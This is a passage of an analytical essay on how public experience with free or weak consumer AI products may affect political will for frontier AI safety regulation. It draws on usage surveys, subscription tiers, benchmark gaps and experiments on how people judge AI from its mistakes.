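# How everyday experience with weak consumer AI shapes political will for AI safety rules

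## The question and three rival answers

Most people know artificial intelligence (AI) through chatbots, the summaries above search results and the assistants on their phones. Governments and legislatures, however, are debating rules for the most capable models, which a handful of companies build and some of which the public cannot use. Voters and many officials have to form a view of those models from cheaper, weaker ones.

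People disagree about whether and how everyday experience with weak consumer AI affects policy. One view is that unimpressive products make people complacent about powerful ones, which reduces support for regulating them. Another is that a steady sequence of products teaches people what is coming and prepares them to regulate it. A third possibility is that bad or unwanted products make people dislike AI, and that this dislike is enough to create demand for rules, however powerful they think the technology is.

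### Consumer AI, frontier AI and the rules at issue

Consumer AI means AI products that the general public uses directly, mostly free or cheap. The standard example is the free, ad-supported version of ChatGPT, described in OpenAI's *AI for human agency*. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. One example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which only a small number of trusted organisations had access to in July 2026, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026).

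Consumer AI and frontier AI overlap. A subscriber may have a near-frontier model on a phone, and a model that leads the field one year may power a free chatbot the next. Axios describes tiers of access that run from free users through paying users, power users and preview users to insiders who test systems no one else can use. Most of the public is in the lowest tiers.

Frontier safety rules target severe risks from frontier AI, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, suggested some early candidates in its February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the company's term for AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI favoured independent audits before the release of new systems, and wanted major governments to have insight into training runs above a certain scale. A law requiring such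 audits would be a frontier safety rule. A city's ban on facial recognition and a county's refusal to let a company build a data centre also restrict AI, and may be popular, but they are not frontier safety rules.

### Political will and its parts

People tend to invoke political will only to explain why a government did nothing. To make the term usable, *Defining Political Will* (Post, Raile and Raile, 2010) defines it as how much committed support a policy has among key decision makers. The fuller definition has four components. There must be enough decision makers to pass the policy and carry it out, including anyone with the power to block it. They must share an understanding of a problem that is on the formal agenda. Their support must be committed, since a weak or insincere preference is easily dropped. And they must see the same policy as a potentially effective solution.

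Voters are outside the four components and influence them mainly through the incentives that officials face. Political will for AI rules is therefore officials' readiness to adopt and enforce them. It depends on stated support (the share of people who tell a pollster that they favour a rule), salience (how much weight people give the issue against others) and officials' own beliefs.

A small example shows how far support and salience can come apart. Suppose that 1,000 people vote in a district, and that 70% of them favour mandatory testing of frontier models. Among the 700 supporters, 2% care enough to choose a candidate on this issue, which makes 14 votes. Among the 300 opponents, perhaps because many work in the industry, 10% would do so, which makes 30. A legislator who backs the bill gains 14 votes and forgoes 30. In general, if *p* is the share in favour, and *a* and *b* are the shares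 of supporters and opponents who vote on the issue, backing the rule pays at the ballot box only when

*p* × *a* > (1 − *p*) × *b*.

In this district, *a* would have to rise above 4.3% before the majority had any electoral influence. That could happen without anyone changing their mind about testing, if some supporters cared more about it. If nobody on either side votes on the issue, both sides of the inequality are zero, and the legislator can follow conviction, party or donors.

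Good Authority (2024), a site where political scientists write for general readers, gives gun control in the United States as an example of a policy that has majority support but fails because a small group of opponents treats the issue as central to its politics. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) compared opinion with law on 39 policies across the American states and found that policy responded strongly to opinion but matched the majority's wishes only half the time. Matsusaka (2025) cites several later studies with the same result. *Defining Public Will* (Raile, Raile and colleagues, 2014) warns against treating majority opinion as public will. Public will, as the paper defines it, requires a shared recognition of the problem and a resolve to keep acting on it together, and a minority can have that resolve when a majority lacks it.

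Salience is hard to measure. Pollsters most often ask people to name the most important problem facing their country. According to Good Authority, critics object that the answers mix how important an issue is with how bad people think things are at present. This is a serious defect for frontier AI, because someone may care a good deal about a catastrophe that has not happened and still name food prices as the most important problem.

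Officials' own beliefs need to be considered separately, partly because officials may misread the public. Butler, Walgrave and colleagues found that politicians judge voters' preferences more accurately when they think an issue matters to voters, though not necessarily when it actually does. An official who assumes that nobody cares about AI may therefore also misjudge what people want. Some officials also form their own views of AI by using it and reading about it, independently of polls.

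### The complacency claim

The complacency claim is best set out as a causal chain:

weak product → low capability belief → low perceived risk → low support for rules → inaction

Capability belief is what a person thinks AI can do now or will soon be able to do. *Bimodal AI Beliefs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a plausible account of how the first link forms. A person hears large claims about ChatGPT, signs up, and tests it with harder and harder questions about a subject they know. When it eventually gets a detail wrong, they dismiss it as a "toy" and stop paying attention. People who use the same technology for work learn how to phrase requests and catch errors, which they tolerate because the benefits are greater. The two groups' beliefs about AI diverge even if they are equally intelligent and equally ignorant of how the models work. Axios' *The three realities of AI* reports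 that Andrej Karpathy, a former AI leader at OpenAI and Tesla, similarly complained in April 2026 that many people judge AI by one session with the free tier of ChatGPT.

Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* is the clearest statement of the political end of the chain. The AI newsletter published it in August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5 to a cool reception. It argues that OpenAI had taught people to expect a leap from each new number in the series, then gave the GPT-5 name to a refinement, and that most observers took the modest gain as a sign that progress was nearing its limit. The article expected policymakers to pick up that story and feel less urgency about preparing for much stronger AI. It suggested that the worst result might be a "false sense of security" among people such as David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI. In this version,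 press coverage influences officials without a fall in public support, and ordinary users play almost no part. Weak AI could therefore lead to complacency through either public opinion or press coverage, and evidence against one route would not rule out the other.

Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, also from August 2025, adds two reasons to expect the problem to persist. People compare a new model with rivals a few months old, and companies now release models so often that each improvement looks small, even when the total is large. Much of the recent progress has also come from reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Their gains are clearest in mathematics and programming, where few laypeople can see them.

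The argument applies beyond GPT-5, because dull releases are likely to recur on any path to stronger AI. If concern rises and falls with each release, officials will swing between alarm and indifference while the underlying trend hardly changes. Such swings are a poor basis for rules that take years to write. It is also hard to predict which releases will impress people. ChatGPT astonished people who had never used anything like it, while the first reasoning models mainly impressed those who already followed the field or had a hard technical problem to try on them. Advocates who accept this argument tend to recommend hands-on demonstrations of dangerous capabilities for officials and a duty on companies to tell governments in advance when they expect a large advance.

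The chain has four links, and any weak link reduces the effect that reaches the end. For illustration, if each link passed on half of the change it received, one sixteenth of the original change would remain. A strong finding about the first link, such as that people lose faith in a chatbot after an error, therefore supports no conclusion about legislation by itself. The second link looks the most doubtful, because people can think a technology both incompetent and dangerous, as most would think of an incompetent surgeon. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, for example, calls language models unreliable in *The growing AI backlash* and in the same passage deplores the lack of responsible regulation.

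If the complacency claim is true, people who have used only weak AI products should rate AI's abilities lower, see less danger in frontier AI, and support frontier safety rules less than people who use strong products. A disappointing release should lower support for the rules or the salience of the issue, and a striking capability demonstration (a release, test result or live showing that reveals what a model can do) should raise them. Officials who relax their position should cite slow AI progress as a reason. It would count against the claim if people who think AI is mostly hype wanted frontier safety rules as much as anyone else.

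### The learning claim

The learning claim starts from the same contact with products and reaches the opposite conclusion. OpenAI made it in the 2023 essay to defend iterative deployment, its term for releasing successively stronger systems as they become ready. The company argued that a gradual transition is better than a sudden one because it gives people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what is happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks in person, adapt the economy and put regulation in place while the stakes are relatively low. It also argued that planning without real use was very difficult, because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for continuous release if the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment shifted.

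Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this argument to Congress in May 2023. In testimony that Transformer quotes, he said iterative deployment had brought people into the debate more effectively than if they had lacked "firsthand experience with these tools". OpenAI has since repeated the argument in *Ten years*, which describes the strategy as one of the company's best decisions and says that it lets people "form intuitions". By April 2026, however, gradual release had become one part of a broader approach to safety, as The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observed. OpenAI sells these products, and its business already requires the releases that the argument recommends. This is a reason for caution, though it does not make the argument wrong.

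The argument depends on the public noticing how fast AI improves. Someone who has used four versions of a chatbot in three years has seen that rate and can extrapolate from it, while someone who tries one chatbot once sees only its current ability and may well conclude that it is low. Obsolete objects that if each increment is too small to notice, iterative deployment produces a "boiling frog situation", in which people get used to every step and never react to the total. It accepts that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did alert the world, but suspects that the strategy may be fundamentally flawed. Transformer is less critical, arguing that iterative deployment had mostly worked until one bad launch damaged it. The learning and complacency claims can therefore both be true, of different products or different users.

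Contact with AI may also teach people that it is useful, and people who find a product useful may want less regulation of the industry behind it. In its essay, OpenAI assumes that understanding leads to suitable rules, but does not show that understanding leads to more rules.

If the learning claim is right, people who have used several generations of AI should have higher and more accurate beliefs about its capabilities than people who have used one or none, and should be more willing to support frontier safety rules. Support should rise over the years as products improve, and officials should mention their own use of AI when they explain why they acted. A rise in support after an impressive release is equally consistent with the learning claim and the complacency claim. Ordinary contact with mediocre products can distinguish them, because it should reduce support if the complacency claim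 is right and, with enough repetition, increase it if the learning claim is right.

### The backlash claim

The backlash claim is that bad or unwanted products make people distrust or resent AI, and that this distrust directly raises their support for rules, regardless of how capable they think AI is. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) presents this as a familiar cycle, seen with cars, television and the internet, in which advocates promise wide benefits, problems accumulate, the public calls for intervention and policymakers respond. Invented facts from chatbots, biased facial recognition and abuses of data all contribute to this backlash.

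*AI populism's warning shots*, an essay from April 2026, presents a more radical version. It describes people who see AI as a project that out-of-touch billionaires are forcing on an unwilling public. These people do not much care whether ChatGPT is useful to them, because they object to the social change it represents. Axios also separates "resisters" from "doubters", who still see glitchy chatbots, but its resisters believe they understand AI and know where it is heading. Their resistance depends on a belief about what AI can do, so the backlash claim in its pure form covers only part of the opposition to AI.

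Some people who worry about severe risks welcome public hostility to AI. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, another LessWrong post, argues that it encourages whistleblowers and journalists, pushes companies into promises that critics can later hold them to, and creates friction in state and local politics. The post also argues that public opinion can stop things more easily than it can start them, which favours caution. A commenter objected that the usual anti-AI view treats superhuman AI as an invention of company marketing, and so doesn't help anyone trying to regulate it.

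That objection points to the main difficulty, which is that anger about AI may not lead to safety rules. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht observes that many of AI's critics also doubt its power, and are more receptive to the idea that it is a scam than to the idea that it is a strong technology with hard trade-offs. Leicht expects that once an AI issue becomes highly salient, policy on it will follow general moods about the economy or big companies rather than the merits of particular measures. Anger about jobs or electricity bills might then lead to a ban on data centres without changing how frontier models are tested. Defenders of the claim can reply that some of these obstacles will slow dangerous development anyway, but this is a weaker result than support for frontier safety rules.

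If the backlash claim is right, a faulty or intrusive product should raise support for rules while leaving people's estimate of what AI can do unchanged or even lowering it. People who think AI is weak should be among those who want it regulated. Demonstrations of AI's capabilities should have little effect on support unless they threaten something people value, such as their work. Support should be strongest for rules about harms people have experienced, and frontier safety rules should gain less.

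### Which evidence can test which link

No single kind of evidence covers the whole chain. Experiments can isolate a cause, but they mostly measure only what people believe or tell a researcher. Surveys measure support for rules, but they are open to a selection effect, in which a difference between users and non-users that existed before the users tried AI looks like a result of use. For example, people who distrust technology companies may avoid chatbots and favour strict rules. A survey would then show more support for strict rules among non-users even if chatbots had changed nobody's mind.

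| Kind of evidence | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Usage data | The starting point: whether people really meet weak products, and how far these lag the frontier | What users conclude from them |
| Experiments on how people judge AI from its mistakes | Weak product to low capability belief | Whether a verdict on one tool extends to AI in general |
| Experiments that put AI in people's hands | Product to capability belief and perceived risk, sometimes to support | Whether the effect lasts, and whether it affects votes |
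| Surveys at one moment | Whether use, capability belief, perceived risk and support go together | Which of them causes which |
| Surveys over time | Whether support and salience move when capabilities do | Other events in the same months |
| Media studies | The route through news coverage, for people who never use the product | How much coverage follows opinion and how much it leads |
| Policy history | The last link, from public support or officials' beliefs to action | Which of several causes was decisive |

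Policy history is the only evidence here that directly shows what governments did. It is also the most limited, because there have been few major model releases and each came amid elections, lobbying and rivalry with China. It is most useful for checking whether officials changed position after a release, and whether the reason they gave was what the model could do, what voters wanted, or something else.

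## Usage data: which AI the public meets, and how far it lags the frontier

The complacency, learning and backlash claims all assume that people have contact with AI products. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 US adults by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center in February 2026. It found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in the summer of 2024, and that 24% used one every day.

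The two totals are not strictly comparable, because Pew asked people in 2024 whether they had ever used a chatbot, while the 2026 figure covers people who say they ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT in 2023, caught it in a mistake and gave up would have answered yes to the old question but could easily answer no to the new one. The complacency claim is largely about such people, and the 2026 total does not separate them from people who have never used a chatbot.

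ChatGPT leads by a wide margin, with 44% of adults using it. Google's Gemini follows with 24%, Microsoft's Copilot with 17% and Meta AI with 14%, while only 6% use Anthropic's Claude. Contact falls steeply with age, as Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, show from the same survey:

| Age | Use chatbots | Use them daily | Use ChatGPT | Read AI search summaries |
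|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 61% | 72% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 55% | 68% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 37% | 59% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 19% | 38% |
| All adults | 49% | 24% | 44% | 60% |

Older Americans vote at higher rates than younger ones but have less direct experience of chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues report that about seven in ten non-users think they are unlikely to use a chatbot in the next year, and that six in ten give lack of interest as a major reason, ahead of worries about privacy and accuracy. A better free model will probably do little to change these people's minds, because they are unlikely to try it.

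More people read AI summaries above search results than use chatbots, and another 10% are unsure whether they have read one. A summary appears without the reader asking for it, and a reader who glances at it learns little about what the model behind it could do. Some people who say they use a chatbot may only have read these summaries. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,021 American adults in March for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Of those who had used Gemini in the past week, 47% had seen it as a search summary and 39% had typed a question into its chat window.

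Use also tends to be light. Ipsos found that among people who had used an AI service that week, 34% had done so on only one day, and 62% had done no more than one or two quick tasks on their busiest day. Four in five had at some time used AI to look something up, but only 37% had used it for technical work such as mathematics or programming, and 9% had ever used an agent, a system that carries out a multi-step task by itself.

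### Who pays, and for what

Larger models cost more to run, especially when they work on a question for a long time, so companies give paying users more access to them. Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, free ChatGPT users could send ten messages in five hours before the service switched to a weaker model, while $20 a month bought up to 1,280 messages a day. Subscribers also got features that free users lacked, such as Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that required at least Anthropic's $20 plan in February 2026, according to CNN's Eadicicco in *No one can agree on whether AI is the next big thing*.

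Estimates of how many people pay for AI depend on what researchers count. The Bank of America Institute, using the bank's customer transactions, estimated that about 3% of American households were paying for AI in February 2026. Ipsos found that 4% of adults paid for ChatGPT themselves and 3% had a subscription through an employer or school. Since 31% had used ChatGPT in the past week, at most about one in eight weekly users paid for it personally. YouGov found a lower share among AI users in general, of whom 8% had an individual premium subscription and 81% used free or basic versions.

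In the middle of 2026, Axios reported that ChatGPT had more than 50 million paying subscribers among over 900 million weekly users worldwide. By December, OpenAI announced over 100 million subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users, or roughly one subscriber for every twelve users. Faisal (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that the new total includes business plans and the old one did not, so the number of individuals who pay may have grown much less than it appears.

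Employers are an important route to paid AI. Ipsos found that 10% of adults had Microsoft Copilot through work or school, a larger share than paid for any single AI service themselves. Epoch AI reports that people with an employer's subscription are far more likely than free users to use AI for work. This could be because employers buy subscriptions for staff whose jobs suit the tools.

In an Ipsos survey, 30% of people with a paid ChatGPT plan could not say which plan they had, and 25% named Pro, the most expensive plan for individuals. The Pro share is hard to believe. In any survey that sorts people by the strength of the AI they use, respondents may put themselves in the wrong group.

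### Reasoning models and the free tier

Until August 2025, ChatGPT subscribers had to pick its strongest models, the reasoning models, from a menu, and few did. When GPT-5 began choosing for users, the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers rose from 7% to 24%. Sam Altman disclosed these figures, and Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, recorded them.

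Before the change, 93% of people on the $20 Plus plan did not use a reasoning model on a typical day, although these models best justified the plan's price. Some probably used one on other days, but the barrier for most was evidently the model menu, since they had already paid. Even after the change, three quarters of Plus subscribers and more than nine in ten free users did not use a reasoning model on a typical day.

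Many free users probably first tried a reasoning model through a rival product, R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 and let people use for free. It was much better than the chatbots they knew, even for people with no skill at writing prompts. Some people gave a similar explanation for the excitement over OpenClaw, an agent that spread in early 2026. They said that many non-technical people, who had known AI as a website that answers questions, were seeing for the first time what the newest agents could do. Both cases suggest that a single product can quickly narrow the gap between the AI the public has seen and the AI that exists.

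OpenAI's free tier improved a good deal in 2026. In July the company released GPT-5.6 in three versions: Sol, the flagship; Terra, which balances speed and power; and Luna, built for speed. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) noted that free users could not use Sol and that their regular chats still ran on an older model. On 6 August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that Luna would become the free default and that free users would also get unlimited text chats and a "Think" button that gives the model more time to reason about hard questions.

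The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* objected that free users had lost the occasional access they once had to the company's frontier reasoning models. OpenAI replied that Luna was better than the model it replaced. Both statements are true, because the free product had improved while the gap between the best model free users could reach and the best model OpenAI sold had widened.

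In October OpenAI moved ChatGPT to GPT-6, and free users received their version a day after subscribers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* give the models for ordinary chats, which with the plans' monthly prices look like this:

| Plan | Price per month | Model in ordinary chats, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Free | None | GPT-6 Luna |
| Go | $8 | GPT-6 Luna |
| Plus | $20 | GPT-6 Sol |
| Pro | Up to $500 | GPT-6 Sol, with GPT-6 Astra as the top setting |

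On 23 November, a version of GPT-6.2 Sol also became available in the same chat window, according to MacRumors (2026). Until then, only paid plans had included Sol.

In July 2026 free users' chats still ran on an older model. Since August they have run on GPT-6 Luna, a small model from the current generation that shares the GPT-6 name with a much stronger one. *一觉醒来，面向12亿用户GPT-6直接免费，OpenAI成“豆包”了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), reported that Luna ranked below two other small models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on a composite index of AI ability. Someone who reads that GPT-6 has solved a famous problem and then tries the free "GPT-6" on a phone is using a different model and has no obvious way to know it.

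### The distance to the frontier

The strongest models now score near the maximum on some of the hardest tests that researchers have set. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Few people have any use for that ability, so a test of paid work is a better guide to what the public is missing.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measured how often AI agents could complete real freelance projects, such as visualising data or coding a video game, at least as well as the professionals whom clients had paid to do them. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

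The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. In February 2026 Eadicicco could still reasonably cite the flawed work in the original study as a reason to doubt the industry's claims. But a person who formed an accurate view of AI in autumn 2025 and never revisited it would have been badly wrong a year later. Someone who uses free chat for recipes and travel tips has little reason to revisit that view, because they don't see an agent complete a week's freelance work.

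Progress is also uneven across tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly every problem in FrontierMath's top tier, but its work fell short of the human freelancer's on about four projects in five. The gap between consumer AI and the frontier depends on the task, and it may be small for ordinary tasks.

### Why paying would not close the gap

Karpathy complained about people who judge AI by the free tier, and about people who laughed at videos of ChatGPT's voice mode failing to work out whether to walk or drive to a car wash. He argued that old and free models did not show what the agents programmers were using by April 2026 could do.

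He then argued that a $200 subscription would not fix the problem, because the biggest gains had come in programming, mathematics and research, while AI had improved much less at searching, writing and giving advice. One reason he gave was that developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works best where a computer can check the result, as it can by running tests on a program but can't for a letter of condolence. His other reason was that technical work is worth more to business customers, so companies put more of their staff on improving it.

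On this account, the people most impressed by AI pay for the best agents and use them professionally in technical fields. They see a model finish in an hour work that would have taken them days. Everyone else sees a somewhat better chatbot. The two groups misunderstand each other because they are accurately describing different experiences.

OpenAI's usage data fit the argument. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by October 2026 practical advice had become the largest category of requests, at 28.1%, while coding help had fallen to 4.6%. Some of that fall may come from programmers moving to specialised tools such as OpenAI's Codex. Either way, the typical ChatGPT conversation is about the kind of task that recent advances have changed least.

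In August, OpenAI announced results from testing its models on medical, legal and financial questions that required factual detail. Compared with the older GPT-5.5 Instant, answers containing an error were 62% less common with Luna, the new free model, and 68% less common with Sol, which requires a paid plan. For every 100 faulty answers from the older model, switching to Luna would therefore remove about 62, and paying for Sol would remove only about six more. This suggests that for everyday questions the age of the model matters far more than the price of the plan. However, OpenAI ran the test itself, and it covered factual questions rather than long projects, where Sol's advantage is probably greater.

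### What an unimpressed user gets right

James Landay, a co-founder of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told Eadicicco that he saw no big difference between free and paid AI, partly because companies keep moving advanced features down to the free tier. Two other academics disagreed. Emily DeJeu of Carnegie Mellon University thought it "misguided" to judge AI by its free versions, and Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, compared the free and paid tiers to an inexperienced intern and a seasoned one. But Etzioni was thinking of deep research and sophisticated documents, which few people ask for. Landay also argued that AI is unusually well suited to code because a machine can test it, and that many jobs don't allow such tests. Karpathy gives a similar explanation, but Landay uses it to warn against expecting the same progress in other work.

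The AI failures that people laugh at are real, and newer models still make errors, though less often. In OpenAI's August test, Sol gave about a third as many faulty answers as GPT-5.5 Instant. Landay told Eadicicco in February 2026 that AI was a helpful tool but still prone to mistakes even in programming, where the gains have been largest.

Regular users will meet such errors sooner or later. If a chatbot gets a share *e* of questions wrong, and its errors are independent of one another, the chance that someone who asks *n* questions gets at least one wrong answer is

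1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*.

If a chatbot answers 1% of questions incorrectly, a person who asks it 100 questions has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. A single mistake is therefore weak evidence of how good a chatbot is, and tells us less than a pattern of mistakes would. An employer is sensible to hesitate before letting a chatbot with such a pattern work unsupervised.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and organisations had to learn how to use them. They distinguish improvements in what models can do from the slower work of building reliable products and reorganising workplaces, and argue that test scores are a poor guide to progress in that slower work. They prefer policies that make society more resilient, and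 warn that drastic restrictions designed for superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

If they are right, someone who finds ChatGPT mildly useful and often wrong has noticed something that enthusiasts overlook. Altman's figures can support their view as well as they support Karpathy's. Reasoning models were available for months and most subscribers ignored them, which is what slow adoption of a useful technology would look like. The Remote Labor Index is harder to reconcile with their view, because it measures finished commercial work and the best score rose very fast. Even so, the leading model failed on more than half of the projects, and a high score does not oblige any company to reorganise around AI.

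The unimpressed user's experience is a much weaker guide to the severe risks that frontier safety rules address. An office needs the right answer every time, but a criminal trying to break into a computer system needs only one success, and can usually tell when an attempt has worked. The same formula applies, with *e* now standing for the chance of success: a model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in 50 attempts 92% of the time. Everyday failures are some evidence about accidents, since an agent with access to a company's systems is dangerous if it is unreliable, but they are very weak evidence of what a determined person could do with the strongest model.

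Usage data does not show what people think of the AI they use. Two people may both ask free ChatGPT for a recipe every evening, and one may see a slightly better search engine while the other is amazed that a machine can do it at all. A usage log can record that someone stopped using ChatGPT after a wrong answer, but not whether that person now distrusts ChatGPT or has given up on AI altogether. Heavy use does not imply a favourable opinion either, since adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots and also the most likely to expect AI to harm society. Some people also get their idea of AI from sources other than products. When Pew asked which technology first came to mind when they heard about AI, about three in ten people named chatbots, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction.

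## Experiments on how people judge AI from its mistakes

The first step in the complacency claim is that weak products give people a low opinion of AI's abilities. Psychologists and economists have tested this by showing people a machine's successes and failures, then measuring what they believe or how they bet. The researchers usually choose at random who sees which mistakes, so the results are largely free of the selection effect that affects surveys. Mistakes lower people's trust, but it is less clear by how much and how far the loss of trust spreads.

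### Algorithm aversion

The best-known early result comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies of statistical forecasts with almost 2,400 participants in total. In three, participants played an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done. In the other two, they predicted how American states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. The human forecasters' average error was larger than that of a statistical model using the same data, by 15–29% for the students and 90–97% for the airline passengers. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's.

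In four of the studies, the researchers varied whether participants saw the model's results before choosing. In each of the four, those who saw them were less likely to bet on the model. Seeing a person's forecasts, which had larger errors, did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the person. Across all five studies, 741 participants saw both sets of forecasts, and 83% of them saw the model outperform the person. The 741 were still, as a group, among the least likely to choose the model.

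It was reasonable for participants to lose some confidence in the model, but not to prefer a worse forecaster. The researchers had told them that "thoughtful analysts" built the model, and its predictions for the students then missed by about 23 percentiles on average. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no forecasts, and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's.

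*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) appears to contradict *Algorithm Aversion*. In six experiments, laypeople followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The two findings are compatible if people start with high expectations of machines and lower them when they see errors. In *Algorithm Aversion*, participants who had not seen the model perform did have more confidence in it than in the human forecaster.

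Control over the result also seems to matter. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Chatbot users can rephrase a question or correct an answer, so they may be more forgiving than people who can only accept or reject a forecast.

### Why an easy mistake looks so bad

Unlike a forecasting model, which does one job, a chatbot attempts almost anything, and its failures do not follow the human pattern. ChatGPT could pass a business school exam while still miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". In *Human Learning about AI* (2025), the Harvard economists Dreyfuss and Raux studied what people infer from such failures. They proposed that people engage in "human projection", assuming that whatever is hard for humans is also hard for AI.

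In their model, a person or machine has some level of ability, and each task has some level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Success on a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one. Designers of school tests make the same assumptions about students. The trouble is that people know how hard a task is for humans but not how hard it is for AI, so they mix the two:

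perceived difficulty for AI = *λ* × difficulty for humans + (1 − *λ*) × true difficulty for AI.

Here *λ* ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much someone projects. At 0 they judge correctly how hard tasks are for the AI, and at 1 they assume tasks are as hard for the AI as for a human. Dreyfuss and Raux derive this formula by modeling a person who starts from human difficulty and adjusts that guess using unreliable information about AI. *λ* is higher when the information is less reliable. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore do not call projection irrational, since someone who knows little about AI has few better places to start.

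A made-up example shows how much projection can matter. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that an AI is able or weak, and then sees it fail an easy task. By Bayes' rule, with even starting odds, the belief that it is able becomes

(chance that an able AI fails) ÷ (chance that an able AI fails + chance that a weak AI fails).

Consider a person who starts out thinking an AI system is as likely to be able as weak, then sees it make one silly mistake. If able agents fail the task 2% of the time, as able people might, and weak ones fail it 40% of the time, the chance that the system is able drops to 0.02 ÷ 0.42, or about 5%, and the person is nearly certain it is weak. But if able AI systems in fact fail this task 30% of the time, the right answer is 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 43%, so the mistake should hardly have changed the person's mind.

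The error persists even when there is good evidence that the AI is able. Suppose the same person learns that the AI has solved a hard problem. Able systems solve it 60% of the time and weak ones 10%, so this multiplies the odds that the AI is able by six. Someone who projects now puts the probability that it is able at 23%, while someone who knows what mistakes able AI systems make puts it at 82%. People who have read about a mathematical breakthrough and watched a chatbot fail a riddle can therefore disagree sharply about AI even if they agree on all the facts.

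### The mathematics experiments

Dreyfuss and Raux tested the August 2023 version of ChatGPT on 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. They measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% of the questions correctly, compared with 67% for the average adult. It got about one question in five wrong at every level of human difficulty, so how hard people found a question didn't help predict whether ChatGPT would get it right.

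In one experiment, 911 paid participants predicted ChatGPT's performance and 222 predicted a random person's. The first group expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest questions right but only 65% of the hardest, which overestimated it on the easy questions and underestimated it on the hard ones. Expectations of humans fell about twice as steeply, from 85% to 30%. Participants also started with a high opinion of ChatGPT, and 43% of predictions about it rated it certain to be right.

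Each participant then estimated the chance of a correct answer to one hard question, saw a success or failure on a second question, and revised the estimate. As the model predicts, a failure lowered the estimate more when the second question was easy for humans, and a success raised it more when that question was hard. But the difference between easy and hard failures was small. For ChatGPT, each 10 points of difficulty reduced the drop by about 0.8 of a percentage point. The easy and hard failures were 68 points apart in difficulty, so an easy failure lowered the estimate by about five points more than a hard one. Participants were much less sensitive to mistakes on easy questions than the person in the worked example.

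Difficulty mattered more after successes. By the same calculation, a success on a hard question raised the estimate about 13 points more than one on an easy question. Most capability demonstrations show AI succeeding at something people find hard, so if people project, these demonstrations will impress them, perhaps too much.

Another experiment showed how projection can lead to excessive trust. Participants assigned 60 questions, one at a time, to a human or an AI and saw whether each answer was right. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard questions, while humans scored 78% on the easy ones and 23% on the hard ones. The best policy was therefore to give the easy questions to people and the hard ones to the AI. The researchers called the AI "Morgan" for 59 participants and gave it a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. They called it a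 "black box" for the other 58. At the end, 34% of the Morgan group gave all the work to the AI and 55% chose the best policy, compared with 15% and 73% of the black box group.

These groups were small. In an earlier round with 309 people, fewer participants in the black box group again gave everything to the AI, but the share who chose the best policy did not increase. Dreyfuss and Raux think it did not increase because many participants misjudged which questions humans found hard. Commercial chatbots look far more like Morgan than like a black box, so their design may encourage the all-or-nothing judgements the economists describe.

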